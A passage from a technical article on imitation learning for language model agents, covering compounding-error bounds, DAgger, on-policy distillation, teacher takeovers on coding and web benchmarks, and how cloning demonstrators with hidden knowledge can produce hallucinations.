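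After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies has an expected extra cost of at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is the error rate of the best single policy, chosen in hindsight, on the states from all the rounds. The extra cost therefore grows at most linearly with the horizon if u stays the same as tasks get longer.

The proof treats each round as a new problem and requires a no-regret learning algorithm, one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy. Ross and colleagues obtain this by assuming a strongly convex loss, which rules out ordinary neural networks. Bagnell reports that the method works well in practice even without the assumption. The guarantee is also weak if the states are so varied that no available policy can imitate the demonstrator in all of them, because ε is then large.

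In the racing game, DAgger quickly reduced failures to almost none per lap, using the same number of demonstrator examples as the clone that failed three or four times per lap. Bagnell also describes a small aircraft that learned to fly between trees almost as well as a human pilot. Its remaining crashes often happened when it dodged a tree, lost sight of it and then hit it sideways while avoiding another. Those crashes came from a lack of memory, which more corrections would not fix.

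A language model agent can learn from demonstrations by another language model. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), a teacher model continues the student's partial attempts.

### A bound without the horizon

For more than a decade, the quadratic bound was the standard argument against plain cloning. Foster and colleagues then proved that cloning can avoid the problem without any interaction. Let Π be the set of policies that training can choose from, and |Π| the number of policies in it. Let N be the number of demonstrations and R the largest possible total reward for one attempt. Regret is the demonstrator's expected reward minus the clone's. If the demonstrator is deterministic and belongs to Π, and training minimises the log loss, then with probability at least 1−δ:

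regret ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / N

For example, with a million policies, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, a thousand demonstrations limit the regret to 0.14. This limit is the same whether the task has five steps or five hundred.

The demonstrator's policy gives every recorded action a probability of 1, so its log loss is zero. Since it belongs to Π, the policy that training selects must also have zero loss, which means it reproduces all N demonstrations exactly. A policy that departs from the demonstrator in at least a fraction q of its attempts reproduces all N demonstrations with probability at most (1−q)ᴺ, which is no more than exp(−qN). The probability that Π contains any policy that does both is therefore at most |Π| · exp(−qN). Setting this bound equal to δ gives q = log(|Π|/δ)/N. An attempt that never departs from the demonstrator earns the same reward, and one that does loses at most R, so with probability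 at least 1−δ the regret is at most R · log(|Π|/δ)/N.

T doesn't appear because each demonstration counts as one example of a whole trajectory, however long it is. Foster and colleagues use a more general proof, which results in the larger constant but also covers demonstrators who vary. It relies on the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions over trajectories:

D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))²

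D² is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when they don't overlap. Minimising the log loss is the same as maximising the likelihood of whole trajectories, so by a standard statistical result, D² is at most 2 · log(|Π|/δ)/N. For a deterministic demonstrator, the regret is at most a constant times R · D².

For a stochastic demonstrator, the general bound on regret has R · D in place of R · D², so it shrinks in proportion to 1/√N instead of 1/N. Making the bound ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many demonstrations, instead of ten times as many. The bound still has no separate factor for the horizon.

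Foster and colleagues' results are consistent with Ross and Bagnell's. Ross and Bagnell take the error rate per step as given, whereas Foster and colleagues fix the number of demonstrations. Longer demonstrations contain more state-action pairs to learn from, so the error rate per step can fall as tasks get longer.

The bound can also depend on the horizon T through R or |Π|. If every step can earn a reward of 1, R equals T. If the policy has a separate rule for each step, log|Π| also grows in proportion to T. Together, these two factors of T match the earlier bound in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, which is proportional to |S|T²/N for deterministic demonstrators, where |S| is the number of states. Language models use the same parameters at every step, which removes one factor of T, and scoring a task only as a success or failure removes the other.

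As Rohatgi and colleagues point out, Foster and colleagues found that cloning with the log loss depends less on the horizon than cloning with the squared loss or a count of mistakes, even when Π contains the demonstrator. Under these conditions, cloning is also optimal in the worst case, so letting the learner consult the demonstrator, as in DAgger, can't improve the worst-case rate. It can still help on particular tasks.

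### When no available policy matches the demonstrator

Online methods such as DAgger often beat cloning in practice, so at least one of the conditions must fail. The obvious candidate is the assumption that Π contains the demonstrator. A small student model may be unable to reproduce a large teacher's behaviour, and a robot may lack information that its human demonstrator has. Rohatgi and colleagues studied how this misspecification affects the role of the horizon.

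To see the problem, suppose training can choose only between policies A and B, and the demonstrator has one fixed answer of T tokens to each prompt. Policy A gives the right answer on 99% of prompts, but on the other 1% it gives each of the demonstrator's tokens a probability of only 0.01. Policy B gives the first token a probability of 0.5 on every prompt and gets every later token right. Policy A is better, since it fails on about 1% of prompts and B fails on half.

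For an answer of T tokens, A's average loss is 0.01 · T · log 100, or about 0.046T, while B's is log 2, or 0.69, at any length. With answers of 10 tokens, A's loss is 0.46, so training selects A. With answers of 50 tokens, A's loss is 2.3, so training selects B. Collecting more data doesn't help, because B has the lower expected loss at that length.

Rohatgi and colleagues measure the damage with an approximation factor. A learning method has an approximation factor of C if, given enough data, its policy's D² from the demonstrator is at most C times that of the best policy in Π. For the ordinary log loss, C can grow in proportion to T even when every policy gives every token a reasonable probability. If some policies give some tokens probabilities close to zero, there may be no finite C.

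Changing the loss can't remove the growth in C if the new loss is still a sum over individual tokens. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for any method that minimises such a loss, C is at least proportional to T in the worst case. The proof also covers Ross and Bagnell's method of training one policy per step, so letting a learner practise in its own states isn't always enough to prevent the growth.

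The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that cloned language models deteriorate this way. It assumes that the policy has separate parameters for each step, whereas a language model uses the same parameters at every step. The best policy in the construction also differs from the demonstrator by a D² of only 2⁻ᵀ. At 50 tokens this is less than one part in a quadrillion, so multiplying it by 50 makes no practical difference. The behaviour of the ordinary log loss in the example with policies A and B is more worrying, because the best policy's failures there are large enough to notice.

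The training data contains enough information to avoid this growth. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a method that compares policies on whole trajectories and keeps C constant, but it requires solving a nested optimisation problem, which is impractical for large models. They also show that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can keep C close to constant, even for a simplified class of language models. When there are only two possible tokens, an efficient algorithm can reduce C from about T to T/k for any fixed k, so developers can gain some accuracy by using more computation.

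### Demonstrators who make random mistakes

Misspecification doesn't explain every case. Developers often distil a teacher into a student with the same architecture, where the student could in principle match the teacher exactly, and on-policy distillation still beats supervised fine-tuning. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, explain this by treating the teacher as a noisy version of a better one. At each step the noisy demonstrator follows the clean policy π* with probability 1−η and takes an action from some noise distribution ν otherwise:

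π_η(a | s) = (1−η) · π*(a | s) + η · ν(a | s)

The learner sees only a demonstrator who makes random mistakes, but it has to remove those mistakes and do as well as a demonstrator who doesn't make them. Foster and colleagues set a different goal, since they compare the clone with the demonstrator who actually made the recordings.

In this model, the number of demonstrations that cloning needs grows in proportion to (1−η)⁻ᵀ, because the chance that a demonstration reaches step T without any noise is only about (1−η)ᵀ. After a mistake, the demonstration may be in a state that the clean demonstrator would never visit. With a noise rate of 5%, the factor (1−η)⁻ᵀ is 1.7 for 10 steps, 169 for 100 steps and more than 28,000 for 200 steps. Sriraman and colleagues prove that every method that learns from fixed recordings has this exponential growth in the worst case, even if it knows η and ν.

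Online access removes this problem. The learner chooses the states by acting, and the demonstrator's answer in each state is clean with probability 1−η, regardless of how many steps came before. When the noise is known, Sriraman and colleagues' algorithm, NAIL, needs a number of rounds that grows with T². A variant for demonstrators that are deterministic apart from the noise works even when the noise is unknown, and the number of rounds it needs doesn't depend on T, provided that the noise is not too frequent and doesn't concentrate on a few actions.

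In one experiment, a small language model was trained to add 31 numbers modulo 7 by writing out the intermediate steps. With a clean teacher, most methods worked and supervised fine-tuning learned fastest. A second, noisy teacher had a 20% chance of an error at each token and produced only noise after its first error. With this teacher, the practical version of NAIL reached perfect accuracy, while fine-tuning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing after more than a million interactions. The main difference between the two on-policy methods is that the student always writes its most probable token in NAIL, whereas standard distillation samples from the student's probabilities.

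The second experiment used GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a teacher with one billion parameters and a student with 270 million. For the noisy condition, Sriraman and colleagues made the teacher's token choices so random that its accuracy fell from 60% to zero. Only one version of NAIL learned anything from this teacher. With the ordinary teacher, all the online methods did much better than fine-tuning, but the student was much smaller than the teacher, so misspecification could explain that result.

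These experiments support the claim that feedback in the student's own states can still help when noise makes recorded demonstrations useless. They are less convincing as an explanation of why standard on-policy distillation works, because that method failed in both noisy conditions. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* offers a different explanation. It finds a lot of noise in teachers' scores for student-written text, and attributes most of the improvement to the student making already unlikely tokens even less likely. If this is right, the teacher's guidance contributes less than the noisy-demonstrator model implies.

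### Noise from training

A clone can also be unreliable when it has plenty of data and is capable of matching the demonstrator. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to imitate controllers of simulated walking robots over 1,000 steps. To make the task as easy as possible, they used deterministic physics, a deterministic demonstrator, 1,000 demonstrations and a learner that could represent the demonstrator's policy.

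The cloning loss fell smoothly during training, but the reward swung wildly. Two versions of the policy one update apart could have almost the same loss but differ greatly in how well they walked. The swings continued when the learner received fresh demonstrations at every update, so a lack of data did not cause them.

Block and colleagues trace the swings to stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which estimates each update from a small random batch of examples. This randomness changes the parameters slightly and barely affects the prediction of a single action, but over hundreds of steps the robot's movements amplify the difference. Foster and colleagues' theorem assumes that training finds the policy with the lowest loss, whereas actual training stops at one close to it. When actions are continuous, such as joint movements, such a policy still makes a tiny error at almost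 every step.

Changing the network's size or architecture didn't solve the problem, nor did standard regularisation. Larger batches and a rapidly falling learning rate helped, but they made training slower or increased the compute it needed. Using a running average of the parameters over recent updates as the policy worked best, because it cancels much of the noise with almost no extra compute. Preliminary experiments with language models showed a similar benefit.

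A developer therefore can't choose between versions of a model by their validation loss and has to run them on whole tasks.

### Must long answers fail?

A popular argument applies compounding error to every model that writes one token at a time. The AI researcher Yann LeCun presented it in a seminar at New York University, and PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reproduces the formula from the slides. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability:

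P(correct) = (1−e)ⁿ

With an error rate of e = 0.01 per token, the chance of an output with no errors is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. The same calculation applies to a clone that cannot recover from its first mistake. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but names two premises that need testing: that errors are independent and that no error can be corrected.

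LeCun states on his slide that he assumes errors are independent, and he called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). This assumption is false for real models. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) found that two language models predicted the last digit of an answer more accurately and confidently when the earlier digits were correct. An error therefore makes further errors more likely, perhaps because mistakes in text are usually followed by more mistakes.

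But rejecting independence doesn't refute the argument. Whether or not errors are independent, the probability of an answer with no errors is the product of (1−eₜ) over its tokens, where eₜ is the chance of an error at token t given that everything before it is correct. What happens after the first error doesn't affect this probability.

The argument also has a third premise, that eₜ stays above some fixed positive level as answers get longer. If the error rate falls instead, the product need not approach zero. Foster and colleagues show that it can fall. Under their conditions, the probability of any departure from the demonstrator has an upper limit that doesn't depend on length, so the average error rate per token has to shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n. With e = 1/n, for example, the formula gives about 37% for both 100 and 10,000 tokens. This result applies when the demonstrations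 are as long as the answers the model has to write, so it doesn't cover a model trained on short answers that then has to write long ones.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that the error rate isn't the same for every token. If an answer has k key tokens with an error rate of e_key, and the others have a much lower rate of e_non, the formula becomes:

P(correct) ≈ (1−e_key)ᵏ · (1−e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

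If an answer has 1,000 tokens, of which 20 are key tokens with an error rate of 1% and the rest have an error rate of 0.001%, it is correct with a probability of 81%. A uniform error rate with the same average also gives 81%. Uneven errors matter because the probability of success then depends more on the number of difficult decisions than on the number of tokens. If a task twice as long has twice as many difficult decisions, the probability of success still decays exponentially with length.

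The premise that no error can be corrected is the weakest for ordinary text. Let c be the probability that a correct state stays correct at the next step, and r the probability that an incorrect one gets repaired. If pₜ is the probability of being correct after step t, then:

pₜ = c · pₜ₋₁ + r · (1 − pₜ₋₁)

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives this equation for a model that repeatedly revises a whole answer. If c and r stay constant, p approaches r/(1−c+r) instead of zero. With c = 0.99 and r = 0.05, the limit is 83%. Lowering r to 0.001 reduces the limit to 9%, so a model that rarely notices its mistakes gains little from being able to correct them.

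A defender of the formula can reply that e should count only fatal errors. If a model writes "Spain", then "sorry, Portugal", and the reader accepts the correction, the word "Spain" never took the answer outside the set of correct ones. This makes the formula valid again, but e is then much smaller than the rate of all mistakes. *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* similarly argues that users need the text to make sense, not to match one particular sequence. A low probability of reproducing a given text is therefore no evidence that the model will fail.

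Errors can also do more harm than the formula accounts for. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes a simple model in which every earlier error raises the chance of another. The failure rate at step t is about q(1+c)ᵗ⁻¹, where q is the initial rate and c now stands for the influence of earlier errors. With q = 0.001 and c = 0.05, the rate rises from 0.1% at the first step to 12.5% at the hundredth. The paper uses the model as an illustration and doesn't fit these parameters to data.

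Repeated attempts can make up for a low success rate on a whole task if a program can reliably recognise success. If each attempt succeeds 37% of the time, ten independent attempts contain at least one success 99% of the time. This works for a mathematical proof or for code with thorough tests, because a failed attempt wastes only computing time. An agent that has emailed the wrong person or deleted a customer's only record can't start again from the original state, so for such actions the premise that errors can't be corrected is nearly true.

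## Drift measured in language model agents, and how it is corrected

The proofs about compounding error describe the worst case for a clone. Bug fixing is a good task for measuring drift in practice, because an agent may take up to 80 turns of searching, editing and testing, and a program's tests can show whether the bug is gone. *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared cloned coding agents with their teacher turn by turn. The longer an attempt lasted, the less the clone's history resembled the teacher's.

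### How far the student strays

The teacher was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The students were two open models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, trained to imitate about 5,000 of the teacher's attempts. Lauffer and colleagues chose ten bugs at random and generated 50 attempts with each model. At every turn, an embedding model converted the history so far into a list of 4,096 numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists.

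Lauffer and colleagues then fitted a bell-shaped distribution to each model's lists and computed the Fréchet distance between student and teacher. If each history were a single number, with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the measure would be:

d = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising steadily. The distance between random subsets of the teacher's attempts stayed very low, so ordinary variation between attempts doesn't explain the rise.

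This is direct evidence of distribution shift, but it doesn't show how much harm the shift does. A student that opens a different but equally sensible file also moves away from the teacher. Each history contains all the earlier turns, so one early difference still affects the measurement at turn 40. The exact values deserve little weight because each distribution was fitted to only ten attempts.

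In *PivotOPD*, He, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured the harm in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks such as heating an egg. A program can compute the shortest way to finish the game from any state, so an action is clearly a mistake if it makes the shortest way longer or the task impossible. The researchers ran three models from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, on 140 tasks, and 59% of the failed attempts contained such a mistake. The first mistake typically came between turns 8 and 12 of 30, and the models then spent another 18 to 21 turns without recovering.

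Most of these mistakes were recoverable. He and colleagues replayed 72 failed attempts by the 8-billion-parameter model, which succeeded 8% of the time without intervention. Replacing the first mistake with the right action raised this to 59%. Leaving the mistake in place but supplying the right action for the next two turns raised it to 58%, which suggests that the failures came less from the mistake itself than from the model's inability to recover from it.

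### Letting the teacher take over

Demonstrations from a competent teacher contain few examples of getting back on course. Lauffer and colleagues produce such examples by letting the student start an attempt and the teacher finish it:

1. A program picks a random turn between 0 and 30.
2. The student works on the bug until that turn. If it submits an answer earlier, the program discards the attempt.
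3. The program rewrites the history in the teacher's usual format, and the teacher continues to the end. Nothing tells the teacher that another model wrote the first part.
4. The program runs the tests and keeps the attempt only if the final code passes all of them.
5. A filter removes attempts in which an agent kept repeating itself.
6. A loss mask restricts fine-tuning to the teacher's turns.

In one of these attempts, the student had to fix a configuration file checker that wrongly rejected a list of files to ignore. It spent 29 turns rereading parts of the same few source files without finding the fault. The teacher then took over, found the code that accepted only a single string, wrote a script to reproduce the bug and fixed it. Training on the teacher's part of this attempt teaches the student what to do after 29 wasted turns, a situation the teacher would rarely have reached alone.

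The method's main idea comes from DAgger, but in DAgger the teacher only suggests single actions, which are not executed. Here the teacher takes over and finishes the task, so the result can be checked with tests. The disadvantage is that after the takeover the states gradually become those the teacher would reach on its own again, and DAgger's guarantee no longer applies.

Lauffer and colleagues tested the method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. Their 32-billion-parameter student had already learned from 2,000 of the teacher's attempts.

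| Further training of the 32B student | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full teacher attempts | 36.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 961 full teacher attempts | 39.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 2,000 full teacher attempts | 40.0% |
| Takeovers, with the loss on the student's turns too | 31.8% |
| Takeovers, without the filter for repetition | 36.4% |

The mixture of 961 takeovers and 961 full attempts did better than 3,000 full attempts, with about a third less data, but the gap of three percentage points is 15 tasks out of 500 and could be chance. Test conditions can also shift a score by as much as the takeovers did. Lauffer and colleagues measured 36.4% for an openly available model cloned on about 5,000 attempts by the same teacher, while its developers had reported 40.2%.

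The loss mask has a much larger effect. When the loss also included the student's own turns, almost the entire gain disappeared, even though every attempt had ended in working code, because the student was learning to make mistakes as well as to correct them. For the 7-billion-parameter student, however, the mask made no difference.

The filter for repetition matters because an attempt can pass the tests without being worth copying. Some bugs are so easy that an agent can get stuck in a loop, come out of it and still fix them. A loop consists of many nearly identical actions, so it has a large influence on the gradient. The filter drops an attempt if the agent takes the same action three times in a row, or reads files at least 20 times in a row. In the 32B experiment it removed only 45 attempts, fewer than 4% of the total, but leaving them in lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points.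 On an easier version of the benchmark, the smaller student solved 11% of tasks after training without the filter, compared with 13.3% with no further training.

Lauffer and colleagues also tested whether the timing of the takeover matters. Students trained on takeovers in the first seven turns solved 31% of tasks, compared with 32.4% for turns 7 to 15 and 32.6% for turns 16 to 30. Later takeovers may be more useful for training because the student has had more time to make mistakes, but the differences are too small to be sure.

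### A teacher's answer at every turn

Li and colleagues stayed closer to the original DAgger. At each turn, either the teacher or the student acts, chosen at random. Whichever one acts, the teacher provides the action it would take, and the student trains on that action.

Training ran for five rounds of 512 attempts each. The teacher acted at every turn in the first round, at 80% of turns in the second and at 60% in the remaining three. Each round trained the student on a new batch of data, whereas the original algorithm keeps adding to one collection. In a second version, the student acted alone for a random number of turns and the teacher then finished the attempt, as in Lauffer and colleagues' method. Unlike in that method, the teacher also provided answers for the student's turns.

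The students were Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in programming. Li and colleagues used 466 of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, because the other 34 didn't run on their system.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
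| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Student and teacher mixed turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Plain cloning accounts for most of the improvement over the untrained models. In part, it taught the students to submit a solution. The 4B student did so for 52% of the tasks before cloning and 98% after. Mixing the two models then added 4.4 percentage points for the smaller student and 6.4 for the larger.

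Li and colleagues also measured how far the 4B student was from the teacher in states the student had reached by itself, using the reverse divergence averaged over the student's own tokens. During supervised fine-tuning, this divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126. With turn-by-turn mixing, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. One would expect the rebound from distribution shift, since the student kept training on the teacher's states while its match with the teacher worsened in the states it reached itself.

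The comparison with fine-tuning isn't entirely fair, because the fine-tuned students learned from the 684 attempts that had passed the tests, while mixing provided up to 2,560 attempts and excluded only those without a valid submission. With equal numbers of training samples, mixing still did better on a subset of 100 tasks, at 26% against a peak of 20% for fine-tuning.

A robotics experiment separates the two explanations more clearly. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) trained a student policy to retrieve objects from a pile. The policy succeeded 66.7% of the time when trained on 26,373 labelled actions from the teacher's own attempts, and 87.8% when trained on the same number of labels in states the student had reached. Using 111,555 labels from the teacher's attempts gave only 78.8%, so the choice of states mattered more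 in that task than quadrupling the data.

Even in the last three rounds of training, Li and colleagues' student chose only 40% of the actions, so the chance that it chose every action in a given run of five turns was 0.4⁵, or 1%. Short departures from the teacher's path may be enough to learn from. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* supports this by varying how long the teacher continues after taking over. On questions that require searching several Wikipedia pages, the benefit levelled off after two or three teacher turns. On a set of command-line tasks, three-turn continuations beat the best plain clone while using 83% less teacher computation.

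A single turn from the teacher model may be too short to show a complete recovery, however, and it is expensive for what it provides. The teacher first has to process the student's whole history at full price. If it continues, it can reuse that work, and commercial providers charge only about a tenth as much for text the model has already processed. But letting the teacher run to the end spends money on states that the student would rarely reach by itself.

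The student models in these coding experiments are all small and perform far worse than the best current agents. The results show how to improve a weak model when a better one is available to copy, but not how much drift remains in the largest models, which make fewer mistakes and may recover from a larger share of them.

### On-policy distillation and its two requirements

In on-policy distillation, the student takes every action and the teacher only scores what the student writes. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, compares ordinary cloning to watching a chess grandmaster, who plays excellent moves but in positions that a beginner rarely reaches. On-policy distillation is more like having a coach grade each of the beginner's own moves.

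Scoring a text takes the teacher much less computation than writing one, because the teacher only has to read it once. The scores also don't depend on the outcome, so training can use unfinished attempts. Thinking Machines Lab started with an 8-billion-parameter model that had reached 60% on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems after cloning on 400,000 examples. On-policy distillation raised it to 70% using about 77,000 prompts. By extrapolation, cloning alone would have needed about two million examples in total to reach 70%. It would have taken an estimated 9 to 30 times as much computation, depending on whether one counts what the teacher would use to write those examples.

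The same article helps explain a result from Lauffer and colleagues, whose 32B student got much worse when they fine-tuned it on its own successful attempts. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned a model on unfiltered samples of its own writing, which should have changed nothing on average, but the model got worse at following instructions. Each batch differs slightly from the model's average behaviour, so each update moves the model a little, and the training gradually turns into cloning an older version of the model. On-policy distillation avoids this by continually collecting new samples and comparing them with a fixed teacher.

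Its first requirement is access to the teacher's probabilities. A developer can get these from a model running on their own computers, but companies that sell access to the strongest models usually return only text.

The second requirement is a student that is already good enough. Training can only reinforce an action that the student sometimes takes. He and colleagues show this with a formula for the average change in the student's score for an action a, where the score is the number that the network converts into a probability:

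change = p(a) · (w(a) − average w)

Here p(a) is the student's probability of taking the action, w(a) is the action's weight, and the average is over the student's own choices. Suppose there are two possible actions, and the student takes the right one 0.1% of the time while the teacher takes it 90% of the time. With on-policy distillation's weights, the change is about 0.009. If the student instead trains on the teacher's choices in that state, the change is the difference between the two probabilities, 0.899, which is about a hundred times larger. Developers therefore usually clone first, so that the right actions are at least possible, and distil afterwards.

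Long tasks make the second requirement harder to meet. In *TCOD*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied on-policy distillation to students with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters in ALFWorld. The students diverged further from the teacher during training, and their success rate fell to nearly zero. Larger students did learn, but their divergence from the teacher still grew with every turn of an attempt. Wang and colleagues leave open whether this happens because the student can't imitate the teacher in such unfamiliar states or because the teacher's own predictions are uncertain in them.

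A mathematics example from Thinking Machines Lab suggests another way the signal can weaken. A student model was asked how many whole ice cubes would be left in a hot frying pan, and it did the arithmetic without accounting for melting. The teacher model, which could solve the problem, gave poor scores to the words that began the wrong line of reasoning but hardly penalised the wrong final answer, because that answer followed naturally from the text before it. Such scores can identify where an attempt went wrong, but they give little help with what to do next.

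He and colleagues found this gap in ALFWorld when they trained the 8B model with on-policy distillation, using a copy of the model with extra information as the teacher. The overall failure rate fell from 79% to 56%, but failures that followed a clear mistake fell only from 51% to 49% of all tasks. Training reduced the median probability of the original mistakes from 0.999 to less than 0.00001, yet the probability of the right action stayed below 1% in every state where those mistakes had occurred.

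Wang and colleagues address this by having the student do only part of the task at first. In one version, the student plays only the first few turns, and the limit rises during training. In the other, the teacher plays most of a successful attempt and the student finishes it, taking over earlier each time until it does the whole task. With this approach, the 1.7B student no longer collapsed, and results improved on ordinary on-policy distillation by up to 18 percentage points.

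He and colleagues add examples of recovery instead. A teacher model reads the student's attempt, picks out likely mistakes and names the right action for each of the next few turns. A copy of the student receives that action as a hint and writes the reasoning that leads to it. The student then trains on this text without seeing the hint. The 8B student recovered from mistakes more than three times as often as with ordinary on-policy distillation. A different student, trained on software tasks, gained 3.2 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 0.2 for the ordinary method. The improvement came from restoring some of the training on good actions the student hadn't chosen, which on-policy distillation had removed.

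### Learning from a teacher whose probabilities are hidden

A developer can still use a teacher that provides only text to edit the student's responses. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, did this for agents that operate websites, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the teacher. They first trained a small student by cloning the teacher's successful attempts, then let it try the training tasks. For each failure, the teacher read the whole attempt and identified the first mistake. It then rewrote the student's responses at that step and every later step, including the student's reasoning, plan, notes to itself and action.

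Each correction responds to a page that the student had reached, as in DAgger, so the training data stays in the student's states. But the rewritten actions were never carried out, so no test confirms that they would have rescued the task. Lauffer and colleagues could check their takeovers, but the takeovers drifted back into the teacher's states.

Training on the teacher's raw corrections mainly taught the student to imitate the teacher's phrasing. The student assigned much lower probability to the teacher's reasoning than to its actions, and the loss is largest on unlikely tokens. The actions that fixed the failures accounted for only a few percent of the loss.

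Ishmam and Marino reduced this effect in three ways. They showed the teacher three samples of the student's writing and asked it to use the same style. They also gave more weight to sentences that help the student choose the corrected action. To find these, they deleted one sentence at a time:

Δ = log P(action | all the reasoning) − log P(action | the reasoning without the sentence)

For example, if deleting a sentence reduces the probability of the corrected action from 0.6 to 0.2, Δ is log 3, or about 1.1. Sentences with a higher Δ than others in the same response receive more weight. A penalty keeps the student's reasoning close to its earlier style while leaving the action free to change.

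On TimeWarp, a benchmark that presents websites in designs from different periods of the internet, a 4B student solved 41.1% of the tasks after this training, compared with 29.8% after cloning the teacher's full responses. Two other students improved from 25.2% to 34.6% and from 29.4% to 39.8%. Much of the gain came from the style of the corrections. When the teacher made them in its own style, with the same weighting and penalty, the 4B student solved only 33.0%.

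Letting the teacher take over and finish the attempt did not work reliably here. The 4B student scored 25.6%, worse than with plain cloning, though the method helped one of the other students. Ishmam and Marino attribute the poor results to the return to the teacher's states and style. Lauffer and colleagues mixed takeovers with full demonstrations and used larger or more specialised students, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

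The students still performed far worse than GPT-5.5, which solved 70.9% of the same tasks. On a benchmark of live websites, every trained student scored below 8%.

### When the teacher is a person

All these corrections depend on a teacher that can answer in any state, as often as the developer likes, which a model can do but a person can't. Li and colleagues collected 2,560 attempts with an answer at every turn. If an attempt takes 40 turns, that comes to about 100,000 answers. At one minute per answer, a programmer would need about 1,700 hours, and would probably take longer than a minute when they first had to read another agent's last thirty turns. A person also can't supply the token probabilities that on-policy distillation needs.

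Robotics researchers have run into the same limit with human demonstrators. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) notes that DAgger can be dangerous because the expert labels actions without being in control of the robot. According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), switching control back and forth can also make the robot oscillate, and the expert then struggles to give a useful correction.

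Having a person take over when a robot is about to fail needs far fewer labels than labelling every state, but someone has to watch each robot constantly. *Physical AI* notes that if the robot asks for help instead, the result depends on how accurately it detects when it needs help.

A teacher model isn't always an option either, because it has to be able to do the task. The developer of the strongest available model has no better model to copy, and for work that no model can yet do, the demonstrations have to come from people. In experiments with model teachers, He and colleagues found that two good turns right after an early mistake rescued about as many attempts as preventing the mistake, and *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* found that short continuations teach most of what long ones do. These results suggest that people may help more by correcting a few steps where agents first go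 wrong than by recording the whole task again.

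## When the demonstrator knows something the model does not

DAgger and the methods derived from it help a student that could choose the right action if it had seen enough examples, but they help much less if the right action depends on a fact the student cannot find out. Suppose the web form also has a postcode field, and the clerk copies Ana Silva's postcode from a letter on the desk. The recording shows an empty field and then a correct postcode, but nothing on the screen shows where the postcode came from. A clone trained on many such recordings has never seen the letters, so it learns to type a plausible postcode into the field.

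The AI researcher Leo Gao argued in 2021 that this is a general defect of behavioural cloning and a source of hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models make. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, list Gao among several writers who made this conjecture.

### From missing knowledge to false statements

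The argument has two premises. The first is that demonstrators use knowledge the model lacks, such as the contents of a letter or phone call, or a fact they learned at school that the model never picked up in pretraining. The second is that the loss rewards the model only for giving the demonstrator's action a high probability, whether or not the model has any basis for choosing it.

Write h for the missing fact. The model can't condition on h, so the policy with the lowest loss averages over its possible values:

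π(a | s) = Σₕ P(h | s) · P(a | s, h)

Drawing an action from this mixture is equivalent to sampling a value of h according to its probability and then doing what a demonstrator who had seen that value would do. A clerk who has read the postcode types it without hesitation, so the model also types a postcode without hesitation, even though it hasn't read one. It therefore states guesses as if they were knowledge, and its output doesn't show that it lacked any information.

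The model can also know something the demonstrator does not. If a labeller doesn't know an answer and writes "I don't know", the model learns to write this about things it does know. This is usually less dangerous, but it makes the model look less capable than it is. The demonstrator and the model can differ in skills as well as knowledge. If a clerk adds up prices mentally and never opens the calculator, a clone that is bad at arithmetic will copy this and type a wrong total, even though the calculator is available.

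The argument doesn't show that cloning must produce this result. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) cite evidence in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model's internal activity carries information about whether its answer is likely to be right. A model could therefore learn to answer when that signal is strong and decline when it is weak. But the demonstrations would have to show that pattern, and labellers say "I don't know" based on their own knowledge, which may differ from the model's.

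### A question only the labellers can answer

Suppose the fine-tuning data contains many questions about when small-town libraries opened. The labellers look up the answers, find the year for 90% of the libraries, and write "I don't know" for the rest. For each library, the model can narrow the answer down to four equally likely years, but it can't tell whether the labellers found the year.

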